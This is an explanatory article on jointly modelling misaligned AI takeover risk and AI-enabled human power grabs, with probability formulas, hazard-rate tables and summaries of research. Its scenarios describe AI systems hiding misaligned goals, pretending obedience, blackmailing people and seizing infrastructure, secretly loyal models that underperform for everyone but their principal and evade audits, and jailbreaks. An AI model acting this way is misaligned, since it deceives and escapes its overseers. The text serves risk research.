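# Joint quantitative models of AI misalignment risk and AI-enabled power concentration risk

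## The two risks and why they are modelled together

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could deprive most people of their say over the future in two ways. AI systems might take control to pursue goals nobody meant them to have. Or a small group of people might use obedient AI systems to seize power and keep it. A joint model estimates the probability of each outcome from one set of assumptions, including how each outcome affects the other.

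Researchers have mostly studied the two risks separately. *PowerBench* (2026), a test of how much language models help users who want to shift power, still treats work on AI-enabled power concentration as a "separate literature" from work on power-seeking by AI agents. Anyone who wanted a single total has had to estimate each risk alone and add the results. The sum is wrong when it counts the same future under both risks, and it doesn't show when a single cause raises both risks.

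### Two scenarios

A misaligned AI takeover, which has probability m, occurs when AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend gain lasting control over humanity. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, call a system aligned, in a narrow technical sense, if it tries to do what its designers or users want. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, describes takeover more broadly, as AI systems seizing power in a way that leads to human disempowerment. The narrower definition used for m excludes cases such as an army of drones disempowering people on behalf of one ambitious general, which belong under power concentration risk.

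The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, contains the elements of the following scenario. A company trains a capable AI system whose goals differ from the intended ones in a way that no test detects. After release, the system behaves well for years because open defiance would risk detection and correction. Copies spread through banks, ministries and factories. Then another AI failure throws society into disorder and shifts the balance of risk in favour of defiance. The copies act together, pay or blackmail people into helping, take over infrastructure and leave humans no way to get it back.

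In a human power grab, a person or small group uses AI to seize power illegitimately and escape normal checks. The letter h stands for the probability of a human power grab given that no misaligned AI takeover occurs.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, describes a scenario of this kind. In 2030 the US government merges frontier AI development into "Project Prometheus" under an invented director, Nathan Reeves. Once the AI can improve itself, Reeves replaces his researchers with systems that answer only to him. He fears that the Pentagon will misuse the technology, so he has every later system built with a hidden loyalty to him. Security tests miss this loyalty because no outside body has AI as good as his. The military buys the resulting drones, tanks and communication networks. When the president moves to escalate a foreign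 conflict, Reeves sends combat robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

If the AI systems around the White House had only pretended to obey Reeves, his coup might have succeeded for a while, until they took power for themselves. The story would then belong under m. Forethought allows for this possibility.

Three more terms recur in both kinds of story. A project is a company, government programme or consortium that develops frontier AI. The lead is how many months of progress the most advanced project is ahead of the next. Takeoff speed is how fast AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. The lead and the takeoff speed interact because AI that does AI research could speed up its own improvement. As an invented example, if a project starts three months ahead of its nearest rival and automated research then makes progress ten times faster, those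 three calendar months contain as much progress as thirty months did before.

### The misalignment argument in six steps

Carlsmith's report is the best-known attempt to estimate the probability of misaligned takeover by breaking it into premises. It concerns AI systems that make and carry out plans, whose models of the world include the effects of gaining power, and that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer real power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. Carlsmith gave each premise a subjective probability, assuming the earlier premises were true.

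| Premise, by 2070 | Credence | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
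| This scales until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, one that drastically cuts the value of humanity's possible futures | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's two 40% estimates, for the difficulty of alignment and for the step from damage to disempowerment, affect the result most. He worried that alignment would be difficult because developers select systems by their observable behaviour and do not directly control or understand their objectives. But he also thought that training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and that ordinary testing would expose many faults before release. On the second estimate, he noted that a trillion dollars of harm, about six Hurricane Katrinas, falls far short of disempowerment. He thought early disasters could prompt recalls, laws and treaties, and he had more hope for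 such corrections if AI improved gradually.

He considered the result unstable. Low and high guesses for each premise gave results from about 1% to 40%, and his own central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood. He also noted that people may fail to imagine a world where the earlier premises are true, and so treat linked premises as more separate than they are.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the total to over 10%, but his note gave no new credences for the six premises. Both figures are now out of date. His 65% credence in the first premise reflected a 2021 view of AI progress, whereas *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that many people now expect human-level general AI within a decade. Setting that premise to 100% and leaving the others unchanged would raise the original product to about 8%. Experts have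 published many estimates since Carlsmith's.

Carlsmith's footnote excluding scenarios in which AI systems "empower human actors in the wrong ways" matters more for a joint model than his 5% total. The 5% therefore covers only part of the risk of catastrophe from AI, and a future in which Reeves rules counts as one without the catastrophe. The closest match to m is 5.4%, the product of the probabilities he gives his first five premises, because m concerns the loss of control, regardless of how bad that loss would be.

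### What makes a coup easier

The literature on power grabs has no equivalent to Carlsmith's multiplication of probabilities. Forethought starts from the fact that ordinary coups need people to carry them out. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies rarely saw even an attempt, because soldiers there stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. Forethought identifies three risk factors that could remove that protection.

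Singular loyalty means that AI systems in an institution openly answer to one person or a small group. A dictator today depends on soldiers, officials and workers who can refuse orders, but AI systems that replaced them might not refuse. Forethought expects public pressure to favour systems that follow the law, so it does not expect slavish obedience by default. However, it worries that leaders will push for obedience to themselves, that designers will struggle to specify what a system should do when an order and a law conflict, and that a war or emergency will cut scrutiny short.

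A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, trained into an AI system, to serve a particular person or group. The most likely culprit is an executive at a leading project. Once AI systems do the research, the executive can order one generation to plant the loyalty in the next, with few or no human colleagues left to notice. The evidence for this risk is thin. Researchers have demonstrated "sleeper agents", models that hide their goals until they can act on them, but Forethought itself describes the deception of today's systems as basic and easy to discover. The argument depends on auditors falling behind, either because their own AI is weaker or because a project denies them its training data.

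Exclusive access means only a few people can use the strongest capabilities in weapons design, hacking, persuasion and strategy. Rising costs, self-accelerating research and government centralisation could reduce the number of frontier projects. Inside a project, executives could keep unrestricted access while their staff lose it, or lose their jobs to the AI. Exclusive access can be dangerous even if the armed forces never deploy robots, because a group with a large enough advantage could secretly build a force of its own.

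The factors reinforce one another. Openly obedient systems can plant secret loyalties in other systems, and secretly loyal systems can underperform for everyone except their principal, which in effect gives the principal exclusive access. Forethought concludes that the risk is higher than it would be if the factors were independent, but does not estimate a probability for any of them. Past coups cannot provide these estimates, because soldiers' reluctance kept coups rare and automation would remove it.

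### Three ways the risks interact

If misaligned systems hold lasting control over humanity, no human group can rule. The probability h is therefore conditional on misaligned systems not gaining such control, and the total risk is m + h(1 − m) rather than the sum of two separate estimates.

The two risks can have the same cause, and takeoff speed is the clearest candidate. Carlsmith argued that rapid improvement gives society less time to learn from alignment failures and gives whoever is ahead, human or machine, a larger absolute advantage. In Forethought's account, the same acceleration can lead to exclusive access. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) compares a sudden AI takeover with the 1973 military coup in Chile, which ended 46 years of democratic rule, and notes that a fast takeoff with few warning signs would leave little time to prepare.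 Competition is another shared cause. Rendall and colleagues expect a race between the United States and China to weaken safety practices, and Forethought expects military rivalry to rush autonomous weapons into service. One risk can also lead directly to the other. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), human misuse can produce misalignment by corrupting the training process.

Measures against one risk can increase or reduce the other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that successful alignment would help a would-be ruler, because nobody can deliberately use AI to dominate the world unless it follows their instructions. They judge that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase misuse risk, though some approaches could in principle leave it unchanged.

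Forethought's view of coups with deceptively misaligned systems complicates the trade-off, because a plotter needs only to believe that the AI is obedient. Obvious misalignment would put plotters off, but hidden misalignment would not. Better alignment of systems that already look obedient may therefore affect who ends up in charge after a coup more than it increases coup attempts. Some measures avoid the trade-off. For example, an alignment audit, which searches a model for hidden objectives, could in principle catch an objective that a chief executive planted or one that arose by accident in training.

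### Abrupt seizure and gradual concentration

Power can also concentrate without a coup. *Extreme power concentration*, published by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes three routes: power grabs, economic forces that make a few actors rich enough to bypass institutions, and interference with people's ability to understand events and coordinate. In its fictional scenario, a company called Apex AI automates AI research in 2029 and wins three of the nine seats on a government council that runs all US AI development. By 2032 AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. By 2035 Apex and a partner firm control the proposals, forecasts and news that other council members see, so their executives don't need to seize the council, although they could.

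It can be hard to say in which year a concentration of power took place. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs avoid this difficulty by defining the end state. A small group must acquire power through AI, use it to severely disempower a majority of people, and entrench the result so that nobody can meaningfully contest it. They say an actor can gain the decisive advantage in AI gradually, rapidly (through an intelligence explosion) or instantaneously (through hacking or force).

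Most of the quantitative material concerns seizure. It is easier to assign a probability to seizure, which either happens by a given date or does not, than to slow concentration, which is a matter of degree. Survey labels blur the difference. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, covers "power centralization" but describes it as leading to unequal benefits and greater inequality, so its ratings of that risk cannot be used as estimates of h. A total calculated from m and h excludes the Apex AI future unless somebody eventually seizes power in it. Slow concentration still belongs in such a model as a cause of seizure, since 80,000 Hours expects concentrated wealth to make a later power grab easier.

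### How far published work has gone

As of October 2026, no published model appears to estimate both m and h with parameters fitted to data, though several do part of this.

The nearest thing to a joint model is a race model, a game-theoretic model in which developers trade safety against the chance of finishing first. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), an unreviewed preprint, models two states that each either race towards superintelligence or pause. The outcome depends on the gap between them, how much the winner gains over the loser, uncertainty about the technology, and the harm from losing control, which can exceed the value of winning. When states judge that harm to be great enough, pausing is in each state's own interest. The model puts domination by a rival and loss of control into one calculation. However, its 15% chance of catastrophe from racing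 is an input that the researchers chose in light of expert surveys, and it treats each state as a single player, so it leaves out seizures of power within a state.

In another race model, from *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), conquest by a rival state and disempowerment by misaligned AI are equally bad. The paper lists this among its most important limitations, since states would probably prefer conquest by humans to destruction by AIs. A model can express this preference with a severity weight, w, which is how bad a human power grab is relative to a misaligned AI takeover set at 1.

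*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models an AI's decision whether to confront its overseers. At each step, the overseers shut the system down with probability p, and the system can confront them first. Confrontation always succeeds by assumption, and the model does not include a human who wants the system's help in a coup.

Rendall and colleagues come closest to a joint qualitative treatment. They weigh a rival's dominance, war and loss of control together and trace all three to the race for superintelligence, but they assign no probabilities of their own. Measurements that could be used in a model of h have only begun to appear. *PowerBench* measures how much a language model helps someone trying to shift power, and whether that help varies with the asker's nationality, the language of the request or the people affected.

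## Combining the two probabilities

The probability of a misaligned takeover, m, applies to every possible future. The probability of a human power grab, h, applies only to futures that misaligned AI does not end up controlling, which make up a share of 1 − m. Power grabs therefore account for (1 − m)h of all futures, and the total risk is

T = m + (1 − m)h

If m is 0.2 and h is 0.1, the total is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. Adding m and h gives 0.30, which is too high by m × h. This error of 0.02 hardly matters when both inputs are so uncertain, but it matters more as the inputs grow. If both are 0.5, adding them gives 1, while the formula gives 0.75.

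Adding the two probabilities is correct if the second excludes futures that misaligned AI controls. An 8% estimate that a small group ends up in charge through AI probably excludes them, in which case the total is 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28. But if the estimate answers the question "if misaligned AI doesn't take over, how likely is a coup?", it is h, and the total has to be calculated with the formula.

### Bounds on the total

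Researchers often have an overall probability for each risk but no estimate of how the two relate. If g is the overall probability of a power grab, including grabs that misaligned systems later overturn, the total is m + g minus the probability that both happen. This overlap can't be negative, so the total is at most m + g, or 1 if m + g exceeds 1. The overlap also can't exceed the smaller of m and g, so the total is at least the larger of the two.

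If m is 0.25 and g is 0.175, the probability that at least one of the two events occurs is between 0.25 and 0.425. At the lower bound, every ruler who seizes power with AI eventually loses it to misaligned AI. At the upper bound, the two events never occur in the same future. These bounds follow from the rules of probability and require no further assumptions about AI. To narrow them, a modeller has to know what makes the two events more or less likely to occur together.

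### When one cause raises both risks

The next example uses invented numbers to illustrate the arithmetic. In it, fast and slow takeoffs are equally likely, and a fast takeoff raises both risks because it leaves less time to correct alignment failures and gives the leading project a larger advantage.

| Takeoff | Probability | m | h | Power grabs, (1 − m)h | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
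| Fast | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| Slow | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.145 |
| Average | | 0.25 | 0.175 | 0.1125 | 0.3625 |

Someone who had only the average values of m and h would get the total wrong, by an amount that depends on the method.

| Method | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Add the averages | 0.25 + 0.175 | 0.425 |
| Treat the averages as independent | 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.175 | 0.381 |
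| Work out each takeoff, then average | 0.5 × 0.58 + 0.5 × 0.145 | 0.3625 |

For given averages, a shared cause lowers the total probability because it concentrates both dangers in the same futures. If rain and high wind each come on one day in ten, and either can ruin a picnic, they ruin fewer picnics when they tend to come on the same days. In the example, power grabs are most likely in fast takeoffs, but misaligned AI already controls 40% of those futures. The last two methods differ by the covariance of m and h, which is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, or 0.0625 − 0.04375 = 0.01875.

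The formula still works on pooled numbers if the researcher averages h over only the futures without a misaligned takeover. Misaligned AI takes over in a quarter of all futures. The remaining 0.75 consists of 0.30 with fast takeoffs and 0.45 with slow ones, so 60% of the futures without a misaligned takeover had a slow takeoff. The pooled h is therefore 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.15, and 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.15 gives 0.3625 again. An expert who estimates h by picturing an average world, rather than one that has avoided misaligned takeover, will overstate it, because a world that has avoided misaligned takeover is more likely to have had a slow takeoff.

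A fast takeoff is still just as dangerous, since the total probability in that case is 0.58. A modeller who discovers a new shared cause may also have to raise the averages, which can increase the total.

Some shared causes push the two risks in opposite directions. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the risks "may even be anti-correlated", because learning that misaligned takeover is unrealistic may raise the probability of catastrophic misuse. The difficulty of alignment is the most obvious candidate for such a cause. If alignment is hard, AI systems are more likely to escape control, but a plotter can't rely on them either. Suppose hard alignment goes with an m of 0.4 and an h of 0.05, and easy alignment with an m of 0.1 and an h of 0.3. The averages of m and h are the same as before, but the totals are 0.43 and 0.37, which average to 0.40, above the 0.381 that independence gives.

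So the correction to the independent estimate could be positive or negative, depending on whether takeoff speed or alignment difficulty accounts for more of the difference between plausible futures. Nobody appears to have estimated which does.

### What better alignment does to the total

If alignment research cuts m by a fifth in both the fast and slow takeoffs from the earlier example, to 0.32 and 0.08, average takeover risk falls from 0.25 to 0.20. But people can still seize power in the futures where this research prevents a takeover, so the share of futures with a power grab rises from 0.1125 to 0.125. This offsets a quarter of the gain, and total risk falls by 0.0375 instead of 0.05.

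Power grabs offset that much of the gain because most of the futures rescued from misaligned takeover are fast takeoffs, where alignment work cuts m by 0.08, compared with 0.02 in slow takeoffs. The chance of a power grab is 0.25 among the rescued futures and 0.15 across all futures that avoid misaligned takeover. When one cause raises both risks, using the pooled h overstates the benefit of alignment work.

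That calculation also holds h fixed within each takeoff. If the alignment research made AI systems more useful to plotters, h would rise. In the example, a 30% increase (from 0.3 to 0.39 in fast takeoffs and from 0.05 to 0.065 in slow ones) brings the total back to 0.3625. The research would then change only who is likely to take over, which is no improvement if the two outcomes are equally bad. The most detailed paper on the trade-off examines whether real alignment techniques have this effect.

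### The trade-off between misalignment and misuse

In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung start from a dilemma about AI that surpasses humans in virtually all cognitive tasks. A misaligned system may disempower humanity, because power is useful for almost any goal, and an aligned one may serve a would-be ruler. The philosopher Simon Friederich argued in 2023 that the second half of the dilemma follows from the meaning of "aligned", because a completely aligned system tries to do whatever its operators want.

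Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't think a definition can settle the matter, because it leaves open whom the system is aligned with. A system aligned with a company's executives may disregard everyone else, but one aligned with everyone whose interests count morally would not disregard any of them.

They add that alignment comes in degrees. A system might be aligned enough not to seize power but not reliable enough for a long conspiracy. A worse case is also possible, in which partial alignment barely reduces takeover risk but still allows single acts of misuse that are catastrophic.

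Alignment can also be static or dynamic. A statically aligned system shares its principal's current goals but doesn't adapt when they change, while a dynamically aligned system does. Someone planning a coup over several years, with changing targets and allies, would need something close to dynamic alignment. Static alignment would be less useful to them but may drift into misalignment, so choosing between the two moves m and h in opposite directions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung leave open which kind current methods produce. Training a model to follow arbitrary instructions seems to produce dynamic alignment, whereas fitting it to a fixed set of human preferences seems to produce static alignment.

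They then go through the methods that developers use or study.

| Approach | What developers do | Likely effect on misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) | Train a model towards the outputs that human raters prefer | Makes the model more helpful to anyone, including people with bad aims; further training can overwrite its original safeguards |
| Constitutional AI | Replace the human raters with an AI model | Makes it easier to train a model to behave as its creator intends |
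| Representation engineering | Insert chosen patterns into a model's internal activations | Can make a model dishonest as well as honest |
| Corrigibility | Build systems whose goals people can correct from outside | Lets whoever controls the correction redirect the system |
| Robustness | Keep behaviour stable when inputs are unusual or hostile | No comparably direct route to misuse; may block attempts to manipulate the system |

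Access determines who can exploit each method. Anyone who can type prompts can try a jailbreak, an input that gets round a model's safety training. Using RLHF requires at least access to a service that lets customers train the model further. Representation engineering requires access to the model's activations, which only developers have unless someone publishes or steals the weights. Company insiders have all of this access, so Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe misuse by designers as the most straightforward scenario. This is also the scenario closest to Forethought's account of an executive who plants a secret loyalty.

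The paper supports its claim about users mainly with jailbreaks and with the small amount of extra training that can undo a model's safeguards. Its examples of what users might then do involve toxic chemicals and pathogens, which are misuse but not a power grab, so this part of the paper provides little evidence about h. The evidence on biological attacks was also mixed. Two tests compared people planning an attack with and without a language model and found no significant difference in the quality of the plans, though later evaluations by AI companies pointed to more useful help.

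The argument about insiders concerns what the methods make possible. Nobody has measured how much any of them changes the probability of a coup, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call their conclusion "necessarily speculative".

The basic argument also compares aligned systems with systems that have had no alignment training, which nobody could use for a complex plan. Today's developers face a different choice, because their models already follow most instructions. A joint model therefore has to estimate how much the next improvement in alignment adds to what a plotter can do. That increase could be far less than the 30% that cancels the gain in the example.

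To avoid raising misuse risk, developers could in principle build systems that follow learned rules of thumb instead of planning, give systems closed-ended goals that are complete once the task is done, or align systems with a broad enough group of people. In practice the paper favours robustness research and AI control, which aims to keep a system safe even if it is working against its overseers. Rules of thumb that training has selected for their usefulness might still include seeking power. A perfectly robust system with badly chosen goals would be hard to redirect, which raises m.

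Agency, a system's tendency to pursue goals on its own over long periods, creates a second trade-off. A highly agentic system with the goal of resisting misuse could probably stop most plotters, but more agency also raises the risk of misalignment. Customers may also not want such a system, since few people would pay for an assistant that refuses to do what they ask.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung write that even if every alignment technique increased misuse, the techniques could still be worth using if they reduced misalignment risk enough. They also expect social measures, such as slowing races between developers, to reduce both risks more often than technical measures do.

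### Takeover risk after a power grab

So far each future has had a single outcome. But a misaligned takeover could follow a power grab, and the grab could change the odds of the takeover.

In the comments on Forethought's announcement of its coup report, a reader supposed that a human takeover is a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, and that it prevents AI takeover by ending the race that causes most of the danger. Anyone who puts the probability of AI takeover above 10% should then regard more human takeovers as an improvement. If that probability is 30%, a human takeover replaces an expected loss of 0.3 with a loss of 0.1, counting an AI takeover as a loss of 1. The reader noted that the argument also assumes that human takeovers displace AI takeovers and free futures in proportion to how likely each was.

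Finnveden, one of the report's three authors, accepted that the remaining risk of AI takeover would be much lower after a coup. The coup would end the race inside the country, and it would be evidence of alignment, since AI systems able to take over a country had handed power to the person who instructed them. But he rejected the proportional assumption. He argued that somebody who attempts a coup has to trust AI systems to carry it out and can't easily use people to supervise them, because most people oppose the plan. Misaligned systems could then take power very easily. If they don't, alignment was probably going well, and without the coup there would probably have been no takeover of any kind.

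Another participant doubted that later risk would fall much, because the international race would continue. Misaligned systems might also keep using a human ruler for as long as that helped them, so their obedience during the coup would be weak evidence that they were aligned. And a successful coup in the United States would show that society had neglected measures almost everyone wants, some of which, such as alignment audits and information security, also protect against misaligned AI.

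Finnveden conceded that a very tight international race would defeat his argument. But he replied that, with a large lead, a ruler willing to stage a coup at home would soon be able to end the race abroad as well. He treated the point about temporary obedience as a matter of definition. If the systems are almost certain to displace the ruler eventually, one can count the episode as an AI takeover, as the definition of m does.

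Power grabs, or attempts at them, may also make AI takeover more likely, because some of the steps involved would help a misaligned system as much as an obedient one. A participant who defended the announcement listed what a plotter would probably do: train AI to hide its loyalties and pass alignment audits, release it without proper safeguards, put one company's systems into the military, and carry out plans from an AI adviser that nobody else has checked.

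Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, reaches a similar conclusion about the period after power has become concentrated. AI systems that work for a powerful ruler start with a lot of power, so they need less ability to seize the rest and take less risk in trying. Bales mentions that some people think Spain's conquests succeeded more in the south of the Americas than in the north because power in the south was concentrated, so one strike at a single centre could be enough.

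These arguments are about different moments, so several of them could be right. A coup attempt might be the most dangerous point. A ruler who survived it might then face less risk than before, or more risk if everything now ran through systems that nobody else could inspect.

### Hazard rates

A model can keep these moments apart by using hazard rates. A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that something happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. Let a be the yearly rate of misaligned takeover while nobody has seized power, b the yearly rate of successful power grabs, and c the yearly rate of misaligned takeover once a human ruler is in charge. If the rates are constant, the probability that one or the other has happened by year t is

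T(t) = 1 − e^(−(a + b)t)

and the probability that a human ruler holds power in year t is

R(t) = b × (e^(−ct) − e^(−(a + b)t)) / (a + b − c)

The rest of the total, T(t) − R(t), is the probability m that misaligned AI is in control by then, and h = R(t)/(1 − m). Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a is 2% a year and b is 1% a year. After 20 years, the rounded figures are as follows.

| Case | Misaligned AI in control | Human ruler in control | Total |
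|---|---|---|---|
| Power grab ends takeover risk (c = 0) | 30.1% | 15.0% | 45.1% |
| Power grab leaves it unchanged (c = 2%) | 33.0% | 12.2% | 45.1% |
| Power grab triples it (c = 6%) | 36.9% | 8.3% | 45.1% |
| No power grabs possible (b = 0) | 33.0% | 0% | 33.0% |

The rate of misaligned takeover after a power grab has no effect on the total probability, because any future with a power grab already counts toward it. The rate does affect who holds power in the end, which matters to anyone who thinks one outcome is worse than the other. It also determines whether preventing power grabs raises or lowers the probability of misaligned takeover. If a power grab ends the risk of takeover, preventing all power grabs raises that probability from 30.1% to 33.0%. If a power grab triples the risk, preventing them all lowers it from 36.9% to 33.0%.

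The first row also qualifies the reader's 10% threshold. In that row, a grab ends takeover risk completely, and the risk of a misaligned takeover within the 20 years is 33% without any grabs. But only about 19% of the futures under a human ruler would otherwise have had such a takeover, because a grab in year ten, for example, can prevent only later takeovers. A researcher who compares the relative badness of human rule with the overall takeover probability, instead of with this 19%, overstates the benefit of a grab.

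Preventing power grabs can increase or reduce misaligned AI takeovers, depending on how often misaligned AI captures the attempts. Suppose that plotters attempt a power grab at a rate of 1% a year, that misaligned AI captures some of the attempts, and that all the others succeed and leave the ruler permanently safe from AI takeover. Preventing attempts then reduces misaligned takeovers if misaligned AI captures more than about 19% of them.

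Finnveden's evidence about alignment needs to be modelled differently, because a coup that reveals good alignment doesn't cause it. A modeller can represent this with two kinds of world that have different rates. If alignment is poor in half of all worlds, and misaligned AI captures 60% of coup attempts in those worlds and none in the others, then a coup in which the ruler stays in charge lowers the probability that alignment is poor from 50% to 29%. The other participant's point is that careless societies have more coups. If attempts are also three times as common where alignment is poor, the probability after such a coup is 55%, slightly higher than before it. Their disagreement therefore depends partly on an empirical question, how strongly weak protection against coups is linked to weak alignment.

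Constant rates are a simplification. Over a long enough period they would bring the total probability close to 1, so any model that gives humanity a good chance of lasting freedom must have rates that fall. Rates could also rise. *Against racing to AGI* raises the possibility that the first human-level systems are safe enough and that dangerous misalignment arises later, in more powerful ones. Similarly, misuse that people prevent for some years could happen after the technology, the institutions or the people in charge have changed. An estimate of m or h is therefore hard to interpret without a date.

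### Harms that make one another worse

Bales's larger argument seems at first to contradict the formula, which caps the total at the sum of the two probabilities, because he argues that AI's harms together may be much worse than their sum. He borrows the word "polycrisis" for this idea and divides it into three claims: AI will cause several distinct harms, interactions will make them much worse than they would be alone, and the result will amount to an existential catastrophe.

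The harms include cyberattacks, disinformation, the spread of biological weapons, unemployment, and concentrated wealth and power. Bales focuses on how some of these harms weaken society's ability to deal with all the others. Inequality can turn people against the state and reduce what it can do. Repeated emergencies can use up money, staff and attention, as Covid did in British hospitals. Wealthy people may not notice a crisis they can buy protection from, and disinformation can prevent agreement on what the problem is. Particular pairs of harms could also interact more directly. For example, cyberattacks might make it harder to keep weapons designs secret.

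He begins with a world in which no single actor dominates, change is slow enough for people to follow, and no AI agent has unlimited ambitions. From there he sees three routes to catastrophe: extreme concentration of power, a gradual handover of decisions to AI, and AI takeover. He grants that one might doubt a takeover in today's society, but the doubts are weaker if society is already in disorder and has lost much of its ability to spot a threat and act together.

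The formula concerns the overlap between two events, whereas Bales is concerned with the size of each danger. Suppose m would be 0.10 if nobody could seize power with AI, and h would be 0.05 if AI systems were never misaligned. If each danger weakens the defences against the other, m might rise to 0.15 and h to 0.10. The total is then 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.10 = 0.235. This is more than the 0.15 from adding the isolated estimates, as Bales would predict, and less than the 0.25 from adding the raised ones, as the formula implies.

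The adjustment for interactions therefore belongs in the inputs. A modeller who multiplied the total by an interaction factor could count the interactions twice, because an expert estimating m may already have a disordered world in mind.

Bales offers no figures and claims only that a polycrisis is plausible enough to study. He deliberately sets aside interactions in which one problem reduces another. For example, a serious AI accident might lead to careful regulation, which would reduce other harms. A society in crisis might also become more wary of AI takeover, although he doubts that this would leave it better off overall.

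No one else has supplied the numbers yet either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets out separate risk functions for autonomous misalignment, misuse, organisational failure and competition. Three of the variables appear in all four functions, so the pathways share causes. But the scores are explicitly not calibrated probabilities, and the function for how the pathways affect one another is only a placeholder.

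## Takeoff speed and lead size as shared causes

A faster takeoff raises both m and h. A longer lead lowers m, because the leading project has time to stop and work on safety, but it raises h, because nobody else can match the project in the meantime. The European think tank CFG sorts its scenarios for advanced AI by two similar variables, the speed of progress and the concentration of development.

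### How fast a takeoff could be

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, published *AI 2040* in July 2026. The scenario branches according to what the US government decides to do about AI. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, describes the timeline of one branch, Plan D, in which companies race at close to full speed. In early 2030 AI takes over coding, and AI software research runs five times as fast as today. The speedup reaches 25 times by the middle of the year, 250 and then 2,000 times towards its end, and 10,000 times in early 2031, when superintelligence arrives. At 250 times today's speed, one month of research is equivalent to about 21 years at today's pace.

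A story can't show that such speeds are possible, but the group bases its forecasts on a quantitative model, the AI Futures Model, and checks them against events. In August 2026 it judged that events were moving at about 70 to 90% of the pace in its previous scenario, *AI 2027*.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, estimated how much AI progress software improvements alone could produce once AI does all AI research. They gave about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress at recent rates would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. These figures come from running a model many times with randomly drawn inputs (a Monte Carlo simulation), and the inputs are guesses about an unprecedented situation. One reader complained that the paper understated how crude such estimates are.

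*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill) distinguishes a feedback loop in AI software, which one project could run on the chips it already has, from loops that also involve designing or making chips. Chip factories take years to build and depend on companies in several countries, so a takeoff that runs on software alone is likely to be both faster and more concentrated than one that needs new hardware.

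### Less time to catch misalignment

Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, thinks AI systems would more likely than not turn on people if companies keep racing. His main reason, given in an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2026 (*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*), is that a capable misaligned system may hide its faults until it is too late to fix them, so developers can't rely on testing to find and correct them.

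He also expects delays to add up. The path to superintelligence may involve several new architectures and many training runs, and developers may have to halt more than once. Four halts of three months each would total a year, as long as the whole takeoff in Plan D. Safety measures may also use compute, which would make training runs longer.

AI could also speed up safety research, which is the best argument against worrying about speed. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers working alone could solve alignment in a decade, but he finds it plausible that a billion aligned AI researchers, thinking at 100 times human speed, could solve it in a few years. The difficulty is getting aligned AI researchers in the first place. A developer can quickly check whether new code makes a model more capable, but has no comparable way to check whether the system that wrote the code is hiding something. Capabilities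 research can therefore speed up before anyone has good reason to trust the same systems with safety research.

### Less time to check the leading project

According to Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), if alignment works, the governing board of the first project to build human-level general AI would by default have the final say over how its systems, and the later systems they build, behave. How much power this gives the board depends on how fast progress is, how long it lasts and how far the project can manage without outside suppliers. Forethought suggests that, at the extreme, the project could automate almost the whole economy, disarm other militaries and stop anyone else from building superintelligence, but calls this speculative.

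Others could still intervene. A company's own government starts with far more force than the company, and can monitor it or take it over. No one at home has that power over a government project, but to get access to the model, other states could threaten war or withhold parts that chipmakers need. These checks take time, because officials have to notice the change, agree on what it means and act while they still have more power. In Plan D they would have about a year. Kokotajlo adds that AI companies are automating their own jobs before other people's, which widens the gap between what insiders have and what the public understands.

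A project that reached such a position and then handed control to elected governments would not count towards h. A faster takeoff raises h because it leaves a small group to decide whether to hand over control.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee rejects a premise behind both arguments. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by thezvi, quotes him as saying that superintelligence doesn't imply near-omnipotence. If Lee is right, a large gap in capability would not give a human or AI plotter control over a state, and speed would matter less for both m and h.

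### What a slower takeoff does to the total

In the example with invented numbers, a fast takeoff had a probability of 0.5 and a total risk of 0.58, and a slow takeoff had a total risk of 0.145. Suppose a measure lowers the probability of a fast takeoff to 0.4 and changes nothing else.

| | Fast at 0.5 | Fast at 0.4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned takeover, m | 0.25 | 0.22 | −0.03 |
| Power grabs, (1 − m)h | 0.1125 | 0.099 | −0.0135 |
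| Total risk | 0.3625 | 0.319 | −0.0435 |

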